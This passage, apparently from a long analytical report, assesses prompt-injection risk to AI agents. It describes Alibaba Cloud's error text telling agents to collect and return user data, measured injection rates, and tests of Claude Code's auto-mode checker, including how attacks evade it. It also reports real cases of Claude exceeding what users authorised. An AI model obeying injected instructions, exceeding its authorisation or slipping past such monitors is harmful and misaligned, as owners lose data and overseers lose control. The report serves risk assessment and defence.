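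Courts may not enforce all of this. Wells Fargo's terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", and a contract cannot simply remove protections that the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) argues that the legal limit may not apply when agents are involved, because a consumer who gives payment credentials to another person may be liable if that person makes payments the consumer did not intend. The rule it cites is about giving credentials to a person, and the association represents banks, which would benefit from that reading. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators are examining whether the banks' terms are unfair.

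Businesses have less protection than consumers. Regulation E generally covers only personal accounts, and Wells Fargo's agreement excludes business accounts from its liability limits. The small-business owner whose agent pays Harlow Paper's invoices would have to rely mainly on the payment limits she had set herself.

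## Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents and how common hostile text is

A spending cap limits what an owner can lose whether or not anyone attacks. How much convenience an owner should give up for such limits depends partly on how often people try to steer agents, which is the first factor in the expected loss. Some ordinary businesses do this. At the start of December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing power, had sent instructions to the agent he was using.

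### An error message written for the agent

The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had an agent query his storage, databases and bills through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, many of the calls began to fail. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of them returned about 7 kilobytes of English text, which told the agent to collect and send back:

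- the user's login name and the e-mail address attached to his code changes
- the computer's public internet address and, for a rented machine, its provider, region and identifier
- the agent's name and model, taken from settings on the computer
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools

The developer's queries required none of this. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the text also contained a threat to refuse the request and an offer of a way to unlock later ones if the agent complied.

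Alibaba Cloud already held whatever was in the customer's cloud account, but it could not read files on his computer. The agent could, and the text was written to make it use that permission for the company. The requested data did not include passwords, but an agent's instructions may describe unreleased work, and a list of its tools would help someone plan an attack. The agent was to send the data to an address on Alibaba's domain, so an allowlist that approved the whole domain would have let the data out, much as Cowork's allowlist let files out through Anthropic's address.

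The developer supplied nothing and never contacted that address. The Hacker News found no evidence that any other agent had complied, and the company has not said whether it received any data. An agent could plausibly have complied. Cornelißen mentions that the model in ARTEX, a security testing framework, ran an injected command even though the framework had marked the text as untrusted. Agents also have good reason to read error messages closely, because Alibaba Cloud offers an "AI Mode" in newer versions of the same tool, in which error messages state the cause of a failure and the next step.

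On 2 December the company said on the social network Weibo that frequent calls by an agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure. It had wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and said it would use the details only for security. It promised to use such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop returning them as prompts. Cornelißen reports that by 7 December the company had not confirmed that the change was in place.

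The explanation does not quite fit the developer's tests, in which a single request was enough to produce the text, as long as it carried the exact string the tool uses to identify itself. Those tests come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce them. James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's calls failed. A company whose systems he was testing had sent it to his AI tool. Nobody has confirmed a connection.

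Other businesses have tried to influence agents for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Stan Ventures reports that Microsoft found the prompts by reviewing AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days.

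An agent allowed to read only text from reputable companies would therefore still encounter some of these attempts, since most people would have trusted their own cloud provider.

### What the counts measure

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the open web. It uses Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that Google also searched. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) covers traffic monitored by the security company's own software. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *Technical Report* (2026) cover add-on skills for agents, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives the first study's sample size and a count by Cisco.

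| Source | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 | Search for 3,963 known phrases, then manual review | Injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Search for known phrases, sorting by a model, then human review | No overall rate; malicious cases rose 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
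| Check Point Research | Prompts seen by its software, January to May 2026 | Automatic detection | Long malicious prompts approached 1% in May |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills from public registries | Confirmation from the skills' behaviour | 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% |
| *Technical Report* | Skills on the ClawHub registry | Automatic scan, then manual confirmation of some results | 76 malicious skills, an incomplete count |
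| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub in March 2026 | Count of one campaign's skills | More than 800, roughly 20% of the registry |

Very few of the injections on web pages were attempts to steal data. Khodayari and colleagues added pages found through two search engines for internet-connected machines and sorted 15,387 injections by purpose, placing some in more than one category. About 8,900 were meant to disrupt a system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 promoted a product, website or person. Only 13 were requests for secret data, and 9 of those were just for the agent's standing instructions. Another 157 were instructions to run a command, such as one that deletes a database.

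In the Common Crawl part of the sample, the websites' own operators wrote 81% of the injections. Many wanted to keep AI systems from copying their pages, which is similar to Alibaba Cloud's stated aim of identifying suspicious automation.

Google likewise found mostly pranks, advice to AI systems that summarise pages, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. Its researchers saw a few attempts at theft, which were generally crude. They saw few signs that attackers had adopted the methods security researchers published in 2025. They also found commands meant to delete a user's files, but thought these were unlikely to work.

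Check Point Research's figure is roughly a thousand times higher than the rate on web pages, but the two measure different things. The report's text describes the figure as a share of everything observed in May, while its chart shows a median detection rate for long payloads. That rate had risen about fivefold since March, while the rate for short payloads stayed fairly stable. Check Point Research infers that injections hidden in outside content are becoming more common, because long payloads are more typical of such injections. But a user can also paste a long hostile prompt directly into a chatbot, and the figure counts detections, whether or not the attacks succeeded.

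Automatic detection also produces false alarms. Google's first searches mostly found harmless text, such as articles about prompt injection, and Khodayari and colleagues kept only 43% of their matches from Common Crawl after reviewing them. Check Point sells software that protects AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. The fivefold rise is harder to dismiss than the 1% figure, unless its software or mix of customers changed between March and May.

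The rates for skills are much higher than the rate for web pages, and these skills were more dangerous. *Do Not Mention This to the User* recorded 86 cases of skills sending data to a server that an attacker controlled. The gap between 0.16% and 20% shows how much one campaign can change the rate in a small registry. Neither figure is the chance that a given user installs a malicious skill, since people do not choose skills at random.

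### Criminal tools and confirmed losses

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents in this way. Check Point Research cites ten verified cases in which attackers placed text on the web to commit fraud, destroy data or steal access keys.

A hostile page is evidence that someone attempted an attack, but confirmed losses are much harder to find. The tampered Cline release reached real users, but only circumstantial evidence links it to Cline's agent. Malicious skills have been available to thousands of people, but the counts above do not show how many of them lost anything.

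Larger losses come from attacks in which criminals use their own agents. Check Point describes one person who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and expose about 400 million records. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for malicious activity. Such cases show what attackers can do with a model, but they don't raise the estimate of how often someone hijacks another person's agent.

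### A year of reading web pages

Suppose an agent reads 200 web pages on each of 250 working days, or 50,000 pages a year. If a fraction r of pages contain a serious attempt at theft or damage, and the agent in effect draws pages at random, then:

chance of meeting at least one in n pages = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Let r be one in a million. This rate is invented and deliberately higher than the measured one. Khodayari and colleagues found about 8 injections per million pages, and only about 1% of these contained a request for secrets or an instruction to run a command, which comes to roughly one page in ten million. The table also shows two higher rates. As in the earlier example, each attempt has a 2% chance of steering the agent, and the permissions let an attacker do £50,000 of damage, but only once.

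| Pages with a serious attempt | Chance of meeting one in a year | Chance that one succeeds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.9% | 0.1% | £50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39% | 1.0% | £500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 9.5% | £4,800 |

In the first row, an owner who assumes the worst case plans for a loss a thousand times larger than the expected one. If keeping the agent away from her accounts would take her an hour a week, she could reasonably decide that the precaution isn't worth it. The growth Google measured would not change this soon. At 32% every three months, the rate would triple in a year, and the expected loss would still be only about £150.

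At the same rate, a company that runs 10,000 such agents should expect about 500 encounters and 10 successful attacks a year, so an event that most individual users will never see becomes routine for the company.

The rate of hostile text can also jump, because posting it takes almost no effort. Most of the hostile GitHub posts that Radware counted went up within an hour, and a single campaign supplied a fifth of ClawHub's skills. An owner who had measured the rate beforehand would have had little warning. Anyone with a mailing list can likewise send the same text to thousands of mail assistants.

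An average over web pages is also a poor estimate of the risk to someone whom attackers have chosen. Fernando Irarrázaval, a programmer, invited the public to e-mail his AI assistant and try to extract a secret file. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports more than 6,000 e-mails from over 2,000 people, so the chance that someone would try to attack this agent was effectively 1.

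None of the e-mails obtained the secret, and Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 6,000 is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.05% per e-mail. However, the assistant had instructions not to reply, so the attackers learned little from their failures. It also inferred that it was probably part of a security exercise. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist injections, and Irarrázaval suspects that weaker models would have done worse. The e-mails still cost him more than $500 in model use, and Google suspended the assistant's account for three days.

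The counts probably miss the most careful attacks. Both searches of Common Crawl relied on known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and an attacker can write something that looks like an ordinary invoice or bug report without using any of them. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. A server can also show hostile text only to agents. Alibaba Cloud's server did this when a request carried its tool's identifying string, so a web crawler would not have seen the text.

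Undetected attempts could raise the true rate well above the measured one, but nobody can say by how much, and a gap in the counts isn't necessarily a hidden attack. Even a rate a hundred times higher than the first row's might be tolerable for an agent that reads public pages and holds little of value. The owner of an agent with a publishing key or a company's customer records would need to know both the rate and how attackers will behave next year, and the available counts don't provide either.

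## Claude Code's auto mode: relying on the model and a checker

An owner who cannot predict how often people will try to steer an agent may still hope that nearly all attempts fail. Claude Code's auto mode is the strongest effort so far to justify that hope. It replaces the owner's approval of each action with a check by a second language model. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode as of version 2.1.283.

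If auto mode works well enough, an owner can give an agent wide permissions without planning as if an attacker held them. Whether it does depends on the second factor in the expected loss, the chance that an attempt steers the agent into doing harm.

### What the checker sees

Auto mode screens both what the agent reads and what it does. Anthropic described the steps in March 2026:

1. When a tool returns a web page, a file or other text, a detector looks for injections. If it finds a likely one, it adds a warning before the agent reads the text.
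2. When the agent requests a tool call, fixed rules immediately allow the safest kinds, such as searching files or editing them inside the project folder.
3. All other calls go to the checker, a separate language model that Anthropic calls a classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons at more length before deciding.
4. If the checker blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

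The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text that tools returned or the agent's own explanations. A stranger's text therefore cannot reach the checker directly, and a hijacked agent cannot argue for its actions. If a file contains instructions to send the project's access keys to an outside site and the agent tries to follow them, the checker sees only that the agent is trying to send out the keys and that the user never asked it to.

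If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user did not name, the checker cannot tell without this text whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. CaMeL's tags would record where the number came from. CaMeL also enforces its policies with ordinary code, whereas the checker makes a judgement that can be wrong. Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate".

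### Approval fatigue

By March 2026, users were approving about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. However, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of requests for single actions. Many had stopped reviewing actions altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

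Anthropic then paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
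|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). If the testers had also reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, and had behaved the same way, the total stopped would have risen only to 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

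The study probably exaggerates the difference. An owner might pay more attention than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the checker could recognise them more easily than an attack disguised as routine work. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that an owner who approves each action by hand should not count on noticing a hostile one.

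Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What the checker misses

How many dangerous actions get past the checker depends heavily on who chose the actions. The table shows results that Anthropic published.

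| Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what an employee had authorised | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, before Anthropic's fixes | 12% |
| The same company's attacks after the fixes | 7% |

Apollo kept some of its attacks secret for the second test, so learning the known attacks does not fully explain the improvement. Outside tests have given much worse results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions never reaching the checker. Some gap is expected because auto mode is designed to let edits inside the project folder skip the checker. Anthropic has kept changing auto mode, so these figures may not describe the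 current version.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the 52 real cases, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Ajar* found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's own message contained the instruction to make it. Auto mode may therefore offer little protection when an attacker persuades the user to paste in a request, as in Anthropic's phishing test. However, Anthropic tells the checker never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

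Anthropic tuned the checker mainly to catch mistakes and overreach, which can happen without an attacker. In one internal case, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

### No successes in 720 attempts

These miss rates describe the checker alone, but an attacker also has to steer the agent's own model. Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure how often attacks got past both. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic did not see and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud.

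None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the reported success rate was 5.83% in a similar mode of Codex and 19.03% without the extra checks. Each model almost certainly faced all 720 attempts, because those percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 720 (42 and 137).

A test with no successes does not show that the true rate is zero. The usual upper bound is the highest success rate p that would still produce n failures in a row 5% of the time:

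(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With n = 720, the bound is about 0.4%, but this counts ten runs of one scenario as ten separate pieces of evidence. If an attack cannot work in a scenario, running it nine more times adds almost no information. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a bound of about 4%. That bound is more suitable for an owner who wants to know how often a new kind of attack would work, since the owner's situation is in effect a 73rd scenario.

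The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted attacks almost as well without it. With permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

A browser test gives better evidence that the extra layers help. Anthropic reported it in the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Against the older Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts (about 406) succeeded without safeguards and 0.08% (one attempt) succeeded with auto mode. Against Opus 5, auto mode reduced the rate from 3.7% to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never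 be fully solved. By the same formula as before, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs' attacks were new to all the models tested, but their writers had refined them against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of those models. Someone who refines an attack against the actual target may do much better. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60–80% of runs, across three variants run five times each, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

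Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". By the start of September, Anthropic had not addressed the finding publicly. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week.

Willison (2026) added a correction in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* three days after first describing the result. A reader had pointed out that the attack was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. The worst-case assumption therefore has to cover anyone who can supply the files an agent works with, even if the agent ignores every instruction in them. Willison also noted that in a few runs Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the hostile program,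 but auto mode blocked the attempt.

### Settings and retries

How well a model resists attacks can depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. In coding tasks, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each goal. When the model used a graphical interface by viewing the screen and clicking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

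The next table adds two later models from the Opus 5 system card. Each cell gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, then the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. All the models used extended reasoning and had no added safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0%; 0% | 17.8%; 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.0%; 57.5% | 7.1%; 50% |
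| Opus 5 | 0.56%; 32.5% | 0.54%; 7.1% |

The attacker and the tests changed between the two system cards, so the rows are not a fair comparison of the models. They still show how quickly a score of zero successful attacks can go out of date. An owner who gave a coding agent broad permissions because of Opus 4.6's perfect score, then upgraded to Opus 4.8, would have been using a model against which attacks succeeded in more than half the scenarios in a newer version of the test. For Opus 5, a detector that screens what the model reads cut successful attacks in the coding tests to 0.18% of attempts and 10% of scenarios.

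The gap between one attempt and many also shows how much an attacker gains by retrying. The table compares test results with the rates expected if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks that people wrote in a competition.

| Model | One attempt | Observed after several | Predicted by independence |
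|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

In all four cases, retrying helped the attacker less than it would have if attempts were independent. Rounding could explain this for Opus 4.7, because a single-attempt rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give a 5.8% success rate after 100 independent attempts. Rounding cannot explain the last two rows, where the weaknesses are probably concentrated in some scenarios, so further attempts in the others are wasted.

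Suppose a model faces 100 scenarios and attacks succeed 0.1% of the time on average. If every scenario has that rate, an attacker who gets 100 attempts at each one succeeds at least once in 9.5% of scenarios. If five scenarios have a rate of 2% and the rest have a rate of 0%, the average is still 0.1%, but the attacker succeeds in only 4.3% of scenarios. Owners as a group are safer in the second case, but an owner in one of the five weak scenarios faces an 87% chance of a successful attack, which can't be seen from the average.

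### Group chats and attackers who learn

Sometimes the weakness is in the software around the model. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran the agent OpenClaw on a real server with working e-mail, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models from early 2026. Overall success ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the route mattered more than the model:

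| Route | Attacks per model | Success rate across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50–100% |
| Files on the computer | 50 | 0–50% |
| E-mail | 50 | 2–20% |
| Public tutorial pages | 50 | 0–20% |

Group chat attacks succeeded every time because OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as if they came from the user, and no model could tell the difference from the label alone. These attacks made up 15 of the 18 that succeeded against Opus 4.6, so an owner could have prevented most of them by fixing the label or keeping the agent out of group chats. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack only once, so the results for the smaller categories are rough.

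They also added a filter on incoming text and rules that checked each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped every attack and interrupted only 1% of calls in ordinary tasks. But they had written some of the rules with these attacks in mind and did not test attackers who changed their methods in response.

Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed list of attacks, or against an automated search that was not built to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead tested twelve defences with attacks revised for each one, using several kinds of automated search as well as human attackers. These adaptive attacks beat most of the defences.

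To revise an attack, an attacker has to learn something from each failure. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which an automated attacker read an agent's replies before writing its next message. A coding agent kept an access key secret through all ten messages. An office assistant in a group chat refused the first request for confidential figures but disclosed them after the fifth message. The assistant got the figures from a second agent that the person asking could not contact, which made the assistant a confused deputy. These were only two runs, on less prominent models, so they cannot give a success rate. Zhou and colleagues stress that a failed attack does not show that an agent is secure, and the office assistant would have passed a test that stopped after four messages.

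Replies helped the attacker in both runs. Even in the unsuccessful one, a harmless error report gave the attacker a new excuse to ask. Irarrázaval's mail assistant, which withstood more than 6,000 e-mails, had instructions not to reply. An owner can similarly keep an agent from telling strangers why it refused.

Anthropic says its tests with adaptive attackers are deliberately harsh. The attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets up to 200 attempts, whereas a real one usually does not know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row also restricts retries, but only within one session. Someone who leaves hostile text where thousands of agents will read it gets a new session with each of them. Attackers can also practise on their own computers, because anyone can buy access to the same model and run auto mode.

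### Reversible and irreversible actions

People who accept these measurements still disagree about what an owner should do. Some think a low measured rate justifies wider permissions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that after the Trajectory Labs results, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". The best argument for this view is that auto mode improves on what people actually do, which is to approve nearly everything or switch the checks off. It also saves time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

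Others argue that any failure rate above zero is too high if an attacker can keep trying. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent tests and would rather run agents that have no access to harmful tools or data. Rehberger draws the same conclusion and recommends a sandbox with limited network access.

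The disagreement matters much less for actions an owner can undo. Suppose an attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, the more favourable bound from the Trajectory Labs test. A hijacked agent could either damage files that would take £200 of work to restore from a backup, or leak a customer database, which would cost £50,000 and could not be undone.

| | One attempt | 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
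| Chance that at least one succeeds | 0.4% | 33% |
| Expected loss from damaged files | £0.80 | £66 |
| Expected loss from the leak | £200 | £16,500 |

Both sides should let the agent edit the files. An owner who trusts the low rate expects to lose almost nothing, and one who expects a determined attacker to get through can afford to lose the £200. Approving every edit would take more time than it saved, and would make the owner less attentive when a dangerous request arrived.

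For the database, the answer depends on the true success rate of an attack, which nobody has measured. If it is 0.01%, a hundred attempts bring the expected loss down to about £500, and the agent's work may well be worth that much. But the test is consistent with both 0.01% and 0.4%, and an attacker like Rehberger may succeed 60% of the time or more. The valuable database is also the target most likely to attract someone willing to make a hundred attempts. An owner with no reliable figure for the expected loss has good reason to assume the worst case and keep the agent away from the data, or let it work there only if it cannot send anything out.

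Some heavy users of auto mode already set roughly this limit. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when Claude works on live infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

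Such reviews seem to need care, since people in the study of testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewers may do better with a few important decisions than with many small ones, as they do with Claude's plans. Nobody has shown that they would catch a well-disguised attack, so withholding the permission is safer when the work can be done without it.

People can also easily misjudge which actions can be undone. Auto mode lets Claude edit project files without a check because the user can review the changes later and restore the old version. This safeguard works only if someone reviews the changes before another program runs the files. In a project that automatically publishes a new version every night, as Cline did, a hostile edit could reach the project's users before anyone had read it.
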